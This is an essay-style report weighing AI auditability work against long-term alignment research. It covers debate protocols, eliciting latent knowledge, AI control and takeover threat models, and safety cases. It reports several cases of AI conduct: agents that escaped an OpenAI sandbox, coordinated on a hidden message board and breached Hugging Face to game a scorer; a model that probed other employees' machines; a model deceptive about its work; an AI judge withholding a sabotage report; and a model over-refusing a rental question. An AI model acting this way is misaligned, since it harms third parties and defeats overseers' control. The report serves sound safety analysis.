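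*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* still narrows the debate to one part of a claim at a time, but changes who chooses the part to dispute. A, now called the prover, splits its claim into parts as before. B, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. A then picks a part and says B's figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. If A cannot find a wrong figure, B wins.

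In a simplified version of the prime number dispute, B gives every range a 99.9% chance of containing no divisor. These estimates are reasonable because one claim in 1,000 is false. They also fit B's view that the number is not prime. To beat B, A would have to know where the figure is too high or too low, but A does not know where the divisor is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that B can always find estimates that A cannot fault on average, using little more computation than A.

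The method can reject true claims. Suppose the number in the same example really is prime. B could still put every range at 99.9%, and A could only correct each figure to 100%, which is too small a difference to win on. A would then lose, because its argument fails if any one of its 1,000 parts fails, and the estimates are not precise enough to rule that out. A long proof has the same weakness if its steps are matters of judgement.

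Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not greatly change the probability that the whole is true. An honest prover can always win with a stable argument. In the software case, the prover might supply many overlapping tests so that the conclusion does not depend on any one of them. The method rejects even a correct claim if the prover has no stable argument for it. Developers would lose some good work, but an honest estimator would still win on average against a dishonest prover.

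This is real progress on a precisely stated problem, but the proof concerns an idealised game. It shows that good strategies exist, not whether training would lead real models to find them. Resolution calls a method like debate "useless" if practical training cannot reach its safe outcomes. Experiments with language models as both debaters and judges have given some encouraging results on standard question sets. But Irving said in June 2026 that models could keep up such an exchange for only a few turns before becoming less accurate. He also said that researchers had no good solution to obfuscated arguments, a year after he and his co-authors first published their proposed solution.

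### Getting a model to report what it knows

Another approach is to get the truth from the model that did the work. Researchers call this eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means the model has the information internally but may not report it.

Suppose the agent that rewrote the security system left an old maintenance account open, and an outsider could use it to read customer records. The agent's internal calculations reflect this, but the staff see only test results, and the tests all pass. When they ask the agent whether outsiders can read the records, they want an answer based on those calculations.

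The obvious way to train the model is to ask it thousands of questions that the staff can check and reward correct answers, but this could teach it either of two habits. It might learn to report what it knows, or to predict what the staff would conclude from the evidence in front of them. Both habits produce the same answers to every question the staff can check, but on the question about the maintenance account, a model with the honest habit says yes and one with the other says no. More training questions of the same kind cannot separate the two habits, and the staff cannot reward the right answer about the maintenance account because they do not know it.

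Asking a model to explain its answer may not reveal how it reached that answer. Irving argues that people often reach an answer by intuition and construct the reasoning afterwards, and that models do the same. To tell whether the stated reasoning produced the answer, researchers probably need other evidence, perhaps from the calculations inside the model. Resolution wants to support research on what models know, along with debate and the theory of how models learn. Auditors would benefit as much as anyone if this work succeeded, because they could ask a model what it had done and rely on the answer.

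### Why recorded failures might come too late

These problems would be less urgent if developers could wait for each failure, study it and correct it. Engineers make most technology safe this way, and this approach is a large part of the case for good records. Irving replies that nearly all the present evidence comes from models whose work people can still mostly supervise. He expects the models' behaviour to change, perhaps suddenly, once people can no longer do so.

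He has seen a small version of this. Around 2022, his team at DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist, and it did fairly well. When they also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions acceptably but readily wrote racist poems. The good behaviour it had learned for answering questions had not carried over to poetry.

Reed objected that Sparrow was a much weaker model and that better ones would surely make the connection. Irving accepted that generalisation may improve as models do, but said that developers rely on it too heavily. He mentioned that Claude Fable, a recent Anthropic model, had treated a mundane question about his rental contract as something like a cyberattack. Both stories show that a model can behave well in the situations its developers tested and badly in one they did not think of, though they provide little evidence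 about superintelligence.

The more important part of his argument is that some training mistakes might be impossible to correct. If a company's training method produces a model that performs poorly, the company notices, loses some time and tries again. This happened at DeepMind, whose Go program AlphaGo sometimes trained against itself until it looked superhuman and then lost to a human player. The team made changes and the program recovered. If the training method instead produces a very capable model with the wrong aims, the model might take control before anyone could correct it.

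Irving illustrates this by supposing that each new model has a 20% chance of a failure of ability and a 20% chance of takeover. Companies could tolerate the failures of ability, since each would set them back one generation of models. But the chance of getting through five generations without a takeover would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The 20% is only an illustration, but whatever the exact figure, a takeover, unlike a failure of ability, would leave people no chance to try again.

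Much depends on whether smaller failures would give enough warning of larger ones. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* presents the opposing view that gradual release, with stronger safeguards at each stage, "helps surface problems early" and provides concrete evidence of what works. Irving agrees that today's models provide some evidence, so people get more than one attempt. But he points out that developers have tried hard to stop reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task, and that their released models still do it. On this evidence, companies can observe a failure many times without learning how to prevent it. That weakens the case for relying on recorded failures, even for readers who doubt there will be a sudden change.

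### Where most of the danger lies

A related argument concerns AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to get around its safeguards. Control depends heavily on monitoring, so it has much in common with auditability work. Control researchers mostly focus on the first AI systems that can do advanced research, and many hope people can use those systems to work out how to align stronger ones.

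Critics of putting auditability first accept that an early AI system might sabotage alignment work, but they regard sabotage as a small part of the total danger and think a disaster is more likely to begin with an ordinary error. For example, a company asks its AI how to align a much more capable successor, and the AI returns a plausible plan with a flaw that the staff cannot see. Monitors find no deception because there is none. The company builds the successor, and the plan fails. A complete log would show the question and the answer, but nobody reading it would know that the answer was wrong.

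Part of the argument for giving alignment priority is arithmetic. Suppose people have an 80% chance of getting safely through the period of early systems and a 20% chance of getting safely through the later period of stronger ones. Their chance of getting through both is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. Adding five percentage points to the chance for the early period raises this to 17%, while adding five points to the chance for the later period raises it to 20%, a gain four times as large because the later odds are worse.

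The conclusion depends on these figures, which are invented. If the chance of getting through the later period were 95%, five extra points would do more good in the early one. The calculation also assumes that a five-point improvement takes about the same resources in either period, although nobody knows how much either would take. The periods are also connected, since an early system that sabotaged alignment research would make the later odds worse. So the argument should persuade someone who already thinks superintelligence is by far the greater danger, but it gives no independent reason to think so.

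### Why the work would have to start early

The history of debate as an alignment method suggests that it could be a mistake to wait until dangerous systems are closer and researchers know more about them. Researchers proposed debate in 2018 and described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020. They published a partial solution in 2024 and a better one in 2025, then had to correct the main theorem in 2026. After eight years, they have a theorem about an idealised game. Each step depended on the one before, so extra money at the end would not have replaced the earlier years of work.

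Money also cannot quickly produce experienced researchers. According to Resolution, a shortage of those who could help found new organisations is already one of the limits on how funders can spend what they have. Resolution described a "race between rigor and danger" when it announced its own $160 million grant, with theorists working at academic speed while companies build superintelligence with more resources and much faster feedback.

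However, Irving does not think that good theory always takes decades. Very few people have worked on the subject, and it may need a good definition more than a lot of difficult mathematics. In that case, he thinks researchers could make progress in six months or a year, especially with AI systems helping to prove theorems. The case for starting now is still strong, but this weakens the claim that a late start would be hopeless.

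### Who would pay for it otherwise

Supporters also argue that companies will fund auditability work on their own. A bank is unlikely to let an agent handle its accounts unless it can see what the agent does, so companies that want the bank's business have to provide logs and monitoring. Few customers will ask for theoretical research on superintelligence. On this argument, foundations and governments should pay for long-term research because the market won't, even if they think both kinds of work are equally valuable.

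Irving thinks that the large AI companies' plans for superintelligence combine training a model to have a good character, some form of scalable oversight, and a lot of monitoring, with hardly any theory. He attributes this less to greed than to experience, since decades of machine learning have taught their researchers that experiments work. Resolution chose to stay independent partly because of "the draw towards urgent pre-ASI safety work" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) inside the companies. It expects to feel the same pull, which suggests that the cause is not purely commercial.

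The companies do some alignment research themselves. OpenAI says much of its internal alignment work goes into methods that can keep pace with more capable models. It also has a commercial reason to care about alignment, because customers want a product that does what they intend. The claim that alignment research is underfunded is therefore convincing for theory and for work that might be useful only if today's methods fail, but much less convincing for the field as a whole. OpenAI makes a similar distinction. It funds outside researchers because some of their ideas would matter even if the dominant methods "turn out not to scale in the way we expect".

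That money went to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute set up in 2025 with other governments, companies and charities. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* says the fund is needed mainly because today's methods of controlling AI will probably be insufficient for more capable systems. Irving, who was then at the Institute, added that alignment was "under-resourced" and progressing too slowly compared with AI development. The announcement also argues that solving alignment would remove lack of trust, one of the largest barriers to AI adoption. If that is right, companies have a stronger motive to pay for alignment than the argument about the market implies.

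Some advisers to the Alignment Project have a technical reason for supporting theory. On the project's website, the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln writes that provable guarantees suit cases where a solution "must be robust to optimization pressure". Training is a search for whatever earns the most reward. If a safety method has a loophole that leads to more reward, a long enough search will tend to find it, even if it rarely turned up in tests. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including those no one has tested.

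According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026), a Stanford group is studying a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning, an aim auditors would share.

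The fund also supports AI control, so its existence does not show that governments put long-term alignment first. Its organisers say they deliberately chose areas they think the AI safety community underrates, which is a judgement about where extra money would help most. Their commitment also may not last. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute said a second round of applications would open in the summer, but according to the Alignment Project's website, applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely this year. For research that takes many years, such an interruption could matter more than the size of any one grant.

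### Can anyone tell whether the research is working?

A company that installs a log can check within a week whether it records the right events, but nobody can test a method for aligning superintelligence on a superintelligence. A sceptic might reasonably ask how funders would know whether their money had achieved anything.

Long-term alignment research has at least one reliable way to tell good work from bad, because mathematicians can check a proof before the system it describes is built. For example, the earlier version of the paper with the theorem on debate contained an error in how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected it, and all three are coauthors on the July 2026 version.

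Irving also counts the discovery of an obstacle as a success. Computer scientists have spent decades trying to determine whether every problem whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. Some of their most famous results show that whole families of methods cannot settle the question. Similarly, a proof that a popular training method must fail for superhuman systems would show companies that they should stop relying on it, and might persuade governments to slow development. The discovery of obfuscated arguments was this sort of success, because it showed exactly what a later version of debate had to overcome.

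But even a correct proof may not apply to real AI systems. Resolution hopes to prove what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which state that a training method's chance of producing unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low with enough data and training time. Researchers have proved such results for some simpler learning algorithms, but not for neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI. Resolution does not expect to prove them for neural networks either, and plans instead to prove them under simplified assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. Such a guarantee also need not specify how much data is enough, which a developer would have to know before relying on it.

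Resolution admits that it knows of no approach that is highly likely to succeed on its own, and it relies on trying several. If it pursued six approaches, each with an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be about 47%. Those are not Resolution's figures, and the real chances are unlikely to be independent. Several of the approaches could fail together if simplified mathematics turns out to be a poor guide to how large models learn.

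Resolution also notes that no existing non-profit that studies alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their most capable models. For now, funders can judge whether the research is sound, but they have little evidence of whether it will make AI safer. Auditability work has a similar gap, since nobody has shown how much harm good records prevent, but its tools already exist and companies can try them.

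### Could it be aimed at the wrong systems?

Researchers who plan for systems that do not yet exist have to guess what those systems will be like. If superintelligence comes from a method nobody uses now, years of work on language models could be irrelevant.

Irving describes three ways to study future AI systems before they exist. Companies mostly train the most capable model they can and experiment on it, which gives good evidence about the next model but perhaps not about a superhuman one. Researchers can also design a small experiment around a difficulty they expect to meet later, as Barnes did when she used human debaters in place of AI systems. Or they can model a superhuman system mathematically and work out how it would behave.

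The mathematical approach depends least on how engineers build the system. The theory of debate, for example, makes assumptions about how much computation each side can do, but not about the kind of program that does it. Irving compares this to physics, where engineers can calculate how a steel beam will bend without tracking individual atoms. The comparison is encouraging, but physicists know from long experience when they can ignore the atoms, and nobody has such experience with superhuman AI.

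Other parts of the agenda are more vulnerable to changes in model capability. Several groups have found that training a model to do one bad thing can change its behaviour in unrelated ways. In one experiment, a model trained to write code with security flaws began to express admiration for dictators. Irving thinks this happens because models learn from human writing which traits tend to go together, and he hopes that developers can use the same effect to spread good behaviour. He acknowledges that the pattern must change as a model goes from human to superhuman ability, and that nobody yet has a theory of how.

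At least once, alignment researchers guessed well and prepared a method before the systems that needed it existed. When Irving joined OpenAI in 2017, two colleagues had tried to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language, and it had not worked. As models improved, it became the main technique for aligning them. This is only one example, however, and people tend to remember the methods that found a use. The technique also depends on people being able to recognise a good answer, so its success in today's models is little evidence about the harder problem of aligning systems whose answers people cannot judge.

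Uncertainty about how superintelligence will be designed is a good reason to support several lines of alignment research and to prefer those that make few assumptions about future technology. It is a weaker reason to wait, because waiting until the design is known would leave very little time for the research.

### Would it be better to halt development?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, shares the concern about superintelligence but argues that the world should halt the development of more capable AI rather than put alignment research first. It holds that researchers cannot finish the work in time.

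Irving's own estimates give this view some support. He thinks the most likely date for superintelligence is two or three years away, though he says it could take ten. Asked when to slow down, he answered "Now", and added that a careful analysis would probably put the right time in the past. If he is right about the timing, a field that took eight years to reach a theorem about an idealised game may well be too late.

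Unlike MIRI, he thinks there is still some chance, and he doubts that any agreement would stop progress completely. He expects that even a pause would only slow development, so somebody would still need to know how to align the systems that eventually arrived. A slower pace would also make more solutions usable. Some safe training methods might cost two to ten times as much as unsafe ones, and a company in a close race could not afford them, but a few months of coordinated delay might change that.

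Research could also help bring about a halt. Resolution says one reason for its independence is that "We might need to yell", meaning that it may have to warn the public if it finds only obstacles. Governments would have more reason to accept a pause if researchers could show precisely why the current methods will fail. But a partial success could persuade companies that they had solved the problem and encourage them to go faster.

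In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen describes a group at Resolution that will carry on in the spirit of MIRI's former team and develop new theory for understanding minds. He writes that this understanding must change fundamentally before anyone can safely build superintelligence. Someone who agrees has reason to want both the research and a halt, since a halt would give the theorists more time.

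MIRI's objection is strongest against the idea that research alone will be enough. If superintelligence is close and nothing slows it down, a larger budget for theory may make little difference. But a research funder cannot simply fund a halt instead of a project, because rival companies and governments would have to agree to it and be able to check that the others were complying. Irving says an international treaty would require monitoring, human audits and inspections, so even those who want to stop development need some of the tools auditability researchers are trying to build.

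## The case for pursuing both together

Some researchers and companies reject ranking auditability work against alignment research. They argue that "near-term" and "long-term" describe the options badly, and that the two kinds of work make each other more useful. The evidence for these two claims differs, and a person could accept either without the other.

### What the labels run together

Earlier attempts at peace between the camps mostly took the camps as given. Seth Baum proposed a reconciliation in 2018, and in 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote about bridging "two seemingly separate communities" of researchers. Prunkl and Whittlestone asked instead whether the labels referred to anything definite. They found that authors used them for four different things:

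- capabilities: whether a project concerns today's AI systems or much more advanced ones
- impacts: whether it concerns effects on society now or much later
- certainty: whether the problem is well understood or speculative
- extremity: whether it concerns harms of every size or mainly very large ones.

All four are matters of degree, and a single author can shift between them. In a 2017 career guide, Miles Brundage, who later founded AVERI, defined near-term issues as those society was already "grappling with" and long-term issues as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, once AI is far more advanced. Under that definition, the problems of a far more advanced system would count as long-term even if the system appeared next year.

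Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" completely hide some combinations, such as present capabilities with distant impacts. For example, today's algorithms might entrench inequality for generations. Much of their own research was in this area, partly because few others worked there.

Their paper is about AI ethics in general, but the same four dimensions can describe the projects at issue here.

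| Project | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An action log for an email agent | Today's agents | Mostly immediate | High, since agents already make such mistakes | Mostly small harms |
| A search for hidden aims in a model | Today's models, with stronger ones in mind | Immediate or much later, depending on the aim | Mixed, since most test cases are planted | From flattery to sabotage |
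| A debate protocol | Systems whose work people cannot check | Unknown, and possibly within a few years | Low | Very large harms |

The search for hidden aims has features of both near-term auditing and long-term alignment research. Auditors run it on existing models and may find nothing worse than a habit of flattering users, but a secret loyalty would matter most in a model much more capable than today's. The debate protocol counts as long-term because of the systems it is meant for, but Geoffrey Irving thinks superintelligence is most likely to arrive in two or three years, about the length of an ordinary research grant. The log is also harder to classify than it looks, since the strictest audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would depend on similar records.

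The near-term and long-term labels are a poor way to sort projects, but researchers still have to choose what to work on. The email log and the debate protocol differ a great deal in capabilities and certainty, and an engineer cannot work full time on both. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that working on extreme problems is in tension with working on well-understood ones, and suggest that this tension may be a central cause of the divide.

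Prunkl and Whittlestone trace much of the remaining dispute to deeper moral and factual disagreements. The moral ones include whether we owe more to people alive today than to future people, and whether the worst off should come first. The factual ones include how fast AI will improve and whether anyone can usefully prepare for systems that do not yet exist. Two funders with the same information about an email leak could therefore make different grants. They ask researchers to state such assumptions openly, which would clarify the disagreement but not settle it.

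### Where one kind of work has helped the other

The best evidence that the two kinds of work help each other comes from failures that a company recorded and turned into tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that some staff were using internally. The model misbehaved in ways that no test before deployment had caught, so the company paused access and then built new tests from the failures. According to OpenAI, improving on those tests also led to safer behaviour in real use. This matters because a model can learn to pass a test without behaving any better elsewhere.

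OpenAI also recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and that staff judged all the actions the safeguards missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, which other reviewers might have rated as more severe, the model found that a resource had disappeared, searched its user's other machines, and tried unsuccessfully to access those of other employees.

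OpenAI did the same with the July attack on Hugging Face. When engineers replayed the recorded activity, the new monitoring raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, that was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. The engineers could not have run this test without a record of the attack. But they already knew what the attack looked like, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch new kinds of attack.

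These are a company's accounts of its own systems, but they do show that records help improve monitoring and model behavior today. The claim that records also help long-term alignment research is still only an argument. Beth Barnes found the main obstacle to debate in an experiment with human debaters, and it is hard to see how a log from a working agent would have revealed it.

Tests of whether alignment training has worked can also help. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report on GPT-6.1 Astra, a model whose release OpenAI cancelled in September 2026. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and it would go ahead with tasks without asking permission. These measurements of alignment changed a commercial decision, although OpenAI was testing its own model.

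Outside checks of this kind have only begun. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, is to place six people inside the company for four months. They will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that no model has attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The fourth claim is about auditability, and the third depends on it, because finding no attempts is little evidence that none occurred if attempts could go undetected.

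Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but points out that it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. It is also uncertain how much such audits can establish, since even the best tool Sheshadri and colleagues tested often missed the planted behaviour.

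The case that alignment research helps auditing rests mostly on reasoning. People cannot review everything that thousands of agents do, so companies use AI models as monitors, and a monitor with the wrong aims may not report problems it finds. In Anthropic's simulation, an AI judge declined to report sabotage it sympathised with. This shows that a badly aligned monitor is dangerous, but not that alignment research will produce a trustworthy one. A reliable method for eliciting latent knowledge would also help auditors, but researchers do not yet have one.

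### An agenda that includes both

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is the broadest statement of the view that AI safety needs several kinds of work at once. It came out of a meeting in Singapore on 18 and 19 May, with participants from 13 countries. They included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, along with academics, staff of government safety institutes and people from civil society. The steering committee had both Chinese and Western members, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan.

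The main report divides technical research into four areas. Risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, and includes research that would enable outside audits. Development covers methods for specifying, building and verifying a system before release. Control means monitoring a system after release and intervening when necessary. Societal resilience prepares institutions for the failures that still occur. It became a separate area this year because incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

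Work on auditability and work on long-term concerns both appear under risk assessment, control and resilience. The long-term work includes research on how to verify that an AI system used to supervise other AI systems is itself trustworthy. The participants consider this problem urgent because developers already automate part of their internal oversight.

A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents:

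- for design and development: least privilege (giving an agent no more access than it needs), traceable identity and auditability
- for testing and deployment: validated deployment, adversarial resilience and multi-agent stability
- for operation and monitoring: runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight.

Auditability is one of the design principles, which fits the point by Nian and colleagues that whoever designs a log decides which rules an auditor can later check. Several others, such as traceable identity and legibility, would also count as auditability work in a broad sense. According to the companion report, the ten principles differ widely in maturity, and practices for systems of many agents are among the least settled.

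The participants single out some topics as critical after the events of the past year: the growing misuse of AI, the safety of models that anyone can download, and methods of evaluation, alignment and control that still work on systems that undermine oversight. But the summary of priorities does not rank the four areas or say how much of a budget each should get. A ranking was unlikely because the writers were collecting points of broad agreement among people from rival companies and countries.

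The participants say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Both points support auditability. They also say that present science does not adequately cover some severe risks, which supports long-term research.

### What OpenAI would require before training

In practice, developers have to decide whether a particular model is safe enough to train or release. A safety case is one way to organise that decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries, and OpenAI mentions aviation and nuclear power.

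OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the argument to training. The company says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by earning rewards for completing tasks. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

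Suppose a company wants to train a new coding agent under these guidelines. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains, the team would first use AI agents and people to check the training tasks for flaws that reward cheating. It would track whether the model recognises tests and set thresholds for blocking the run. The automated graders would not see the model's chain of thought, because a model penalised for suspicious reasoning might learn to hide it, leaving monitors without that evidence. This training rule is meant to keep the model open to inspection.

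The team would also have to contain and monitor the agent. The team would attack its own sandbox to find gaps, and store transcripts of the agent's actions in a form nobody can edit. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the run stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert from monitoring within a set time.

Before training began, a colleague would look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report, which the team would have to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would each have a veto. Auditors would get enough access to check that the case was valid. After a serious incident, researchers would investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and the company would publish their findings.

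The guidelines combine auditability and alignment more closely than a list of research topics can, since a weakness in one part can stop the whole run. But The Indian Express notes that they cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. Their alignment measures concern the model now in training and do not cover methods for supervising work that nobody can check.

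In a later post, OpenAI said that its reliance on each safeguard should change over a model's life. During training, when the company knows less about a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that alignment and system-level controls matter more as a model gains wider access. This comes closer to setting priorities than anything in the Singapore agenda, although the priorities are among safeguards for one model rather than among research fields.

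Austin Long, a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance community, thinks that safety cases will need long-term theory whether or not their writers want it. To assess an ordinary system, engineers draw a boundary around the parts they are responsible for and specify the conditions in which people will use it. Long (2026) argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that applying these methods to very capable AI immediately raises the scientific problems that researchers in agent foundations (the theory of what agents are and how they pursue goals) already study. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, a boundary drawn around OpenAI's sandbox would have left out the company that was harmed. Long's argument is a good reason to expect near-term auditing and long-term alignment research to overlap, though the paper does not claim that the theory is ready.

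Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, draws a harsher conclusion in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026). He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while companies pressed them to approve. The likely result, he writes, is "safetywashing", in which companies carry on dangerously with a stamp of approval.

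Part of Westover's criticism concerns plans that only block dangerous deployments, and OpenAI's guidelines avoid some of it because they apply from training onward. His main point still applies to them. If alignment researchers do not yet know what would count as good evidence, a tamper-evident record, a dissenting report and three vetoes will not provide the answer. Westover would slow AI development now, while researchers work on alignment and on a proper science of risk assessment.

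### The trouble with a list of everything

A funder could accept nearly all of this and still not know how to divide its money, because an area can be overfunded even if its work helps the others. A foundation with $10 million that wants to follow the Singapore agenda might give $2.5 million to each area, but that is also a judgement about priorities. An even split makes sense only if the last dollar in each area does about as much good as the last dollar in the others, and nothing in the agenda shows that it does.

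Broad labels create a second problem. If "alignment" includes training today's chatbots to refuse harmful requests, testing them for flattery and investigating their failures, the foundation could spend its whole $10 million on alignment without funding any work on obfuscated arguments. Some alignment researchers fear this, and complain that each new term they invent for the hard part of the problem soon comes to mean something easier. The reverse can also happen, since a government might fund "oversight" to protect the customers of banks that use agents and end up paying for theorems about idealised debates.

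This can happen without bad faith. Applicants describe their work in whatever terms a funder has announced, and many of those descriptions are true because the fields overlap. The more persuasive the argument that everything is connected, the easier it is to justify any grant under any heading.

This is a serious objection to using the joint view to guide spending, though it does not refute the demonstrated links. To answer it, supporters would need to say which link a grant is meant to strengthen and how to tell whether it did.

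### What a funder would need to add

Funders could start by describing every grant by the four dimensions instead of by a label, and publishing the totals. A foundation that believed it was dividing its money equally might then discover that nine-tenths of it went to well-understood problems in current systems, and could decide whether that was right.

Claims that one project will help another also need checking. If an engineer says that a logging project will give alignment researchers real failures to study, the funder should ask which researchers will see the logs and on what terms. Access is a practical difficulty even under OpenAI's guidelines. According to 卜, employees could apply for the original transcripts of an incident, while the public would receive the conclusions. A university group may therefore not get the benefit OpenAI found in its own records unless somebody pays for secure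 access and a company agrees to it.

The next grant should go to whatever is holding the other work back. Suppose one $1 million grant would pay for recording thousands more failures, and another would let outside researchers study failures that a company has already recorded but nobody has had time to examine. The second would help alignment research more, even though the first would produce more data. If the company's records omitted the relevant details, the first would help more.

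Some work may also have to reach a standard before other work can safely proceed. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports OpenAI's 30 November proposal that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would be whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. To help companies agree on when a threshold applies, OpenAI suggests measuring models partly by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

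Such a rule requires monitoring to come first, but not to receive most of the money. It is also a rule for developers. A funder who accepted the order would still have to pay for both from the beginning, because the theory of debate has advanced so slowly that long-term research delayed until monitoring passed its test would probably start too late to help with the systems beyond the threshold.

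## Whether logs, monitoring and audits will keep working as AI systems improve

Requiring developers to be able to monitor their models before building more powerful ones makes sense only if monitoring can keep working as models improve. If logs, monitors and audits stop working on stronger systems, auditability work will be useful only briefly, which strengthens the case for putting alignment research first. That case is weaker if they keep working, because researchers will have more time and better evidence.

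The answer may differ for logs, monitoring and audits because they depend on different things. An action log is useful as long as the agent can't falsify it and somebody reads it. A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought also depends on the model writing down its real reasoning in words the monitor can follow. An audit depends on the model behaving much the same under examination as it does in use, unless the auditors can examine more than its behaviour.

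### What investigators could reconstruct at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can break into software. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Many of them found a way to exchange messages, some reached the internet on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Most ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released to the public.

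Hugging Face reconstructed much of the OpenAI agent's attack on it. The company's timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Staff matched these actions against the company's own platform logs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI models took hours to do an analysis that would usually take days.

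This is good evidence that people can reconstruct a large attack by AI agents, but 17,600 counts only the actions that Hugging Face recovered. Nobody has published the total, so we can't calculate the coverage rate that Nian and colleagues would ask for. The reconstruction also depended partly on luck, because the agents had used a third party's computer as their base and Hugging Face's staff managed to retrieve some of the agents' logs from it while stopping the attack.

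It took records from both Hugging Face and OpenAI to establish who was responsible for the attack. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind it. According to OpenAI's incident report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files their agents had stored. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

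Records of the agents' actions were also a poor guide to their motives. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test answers. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control, sent three investigators to OpenAI, where they could also read the agents' reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer.

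OpenAI used the records to look for a cause. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI could not have found this pattern without a record of the messages. Engineers can act on it by removing impossible tasks from the test.

### The warnings before the breach

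OpenAI's monitoring tools raised alarms before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's own report gives the sequence of events.

| Date | What staff or tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on using the board |
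| 27 June | An alarm about unusual activity in the research network, which staff traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A shared service had crashed, and staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alarm about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the test and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

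The alarm of 27 June came two weeks before the breach. Staff investigated and correctly identified the source, but misjudged how serious it was. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand the significance of the message board, even after the crash in July.

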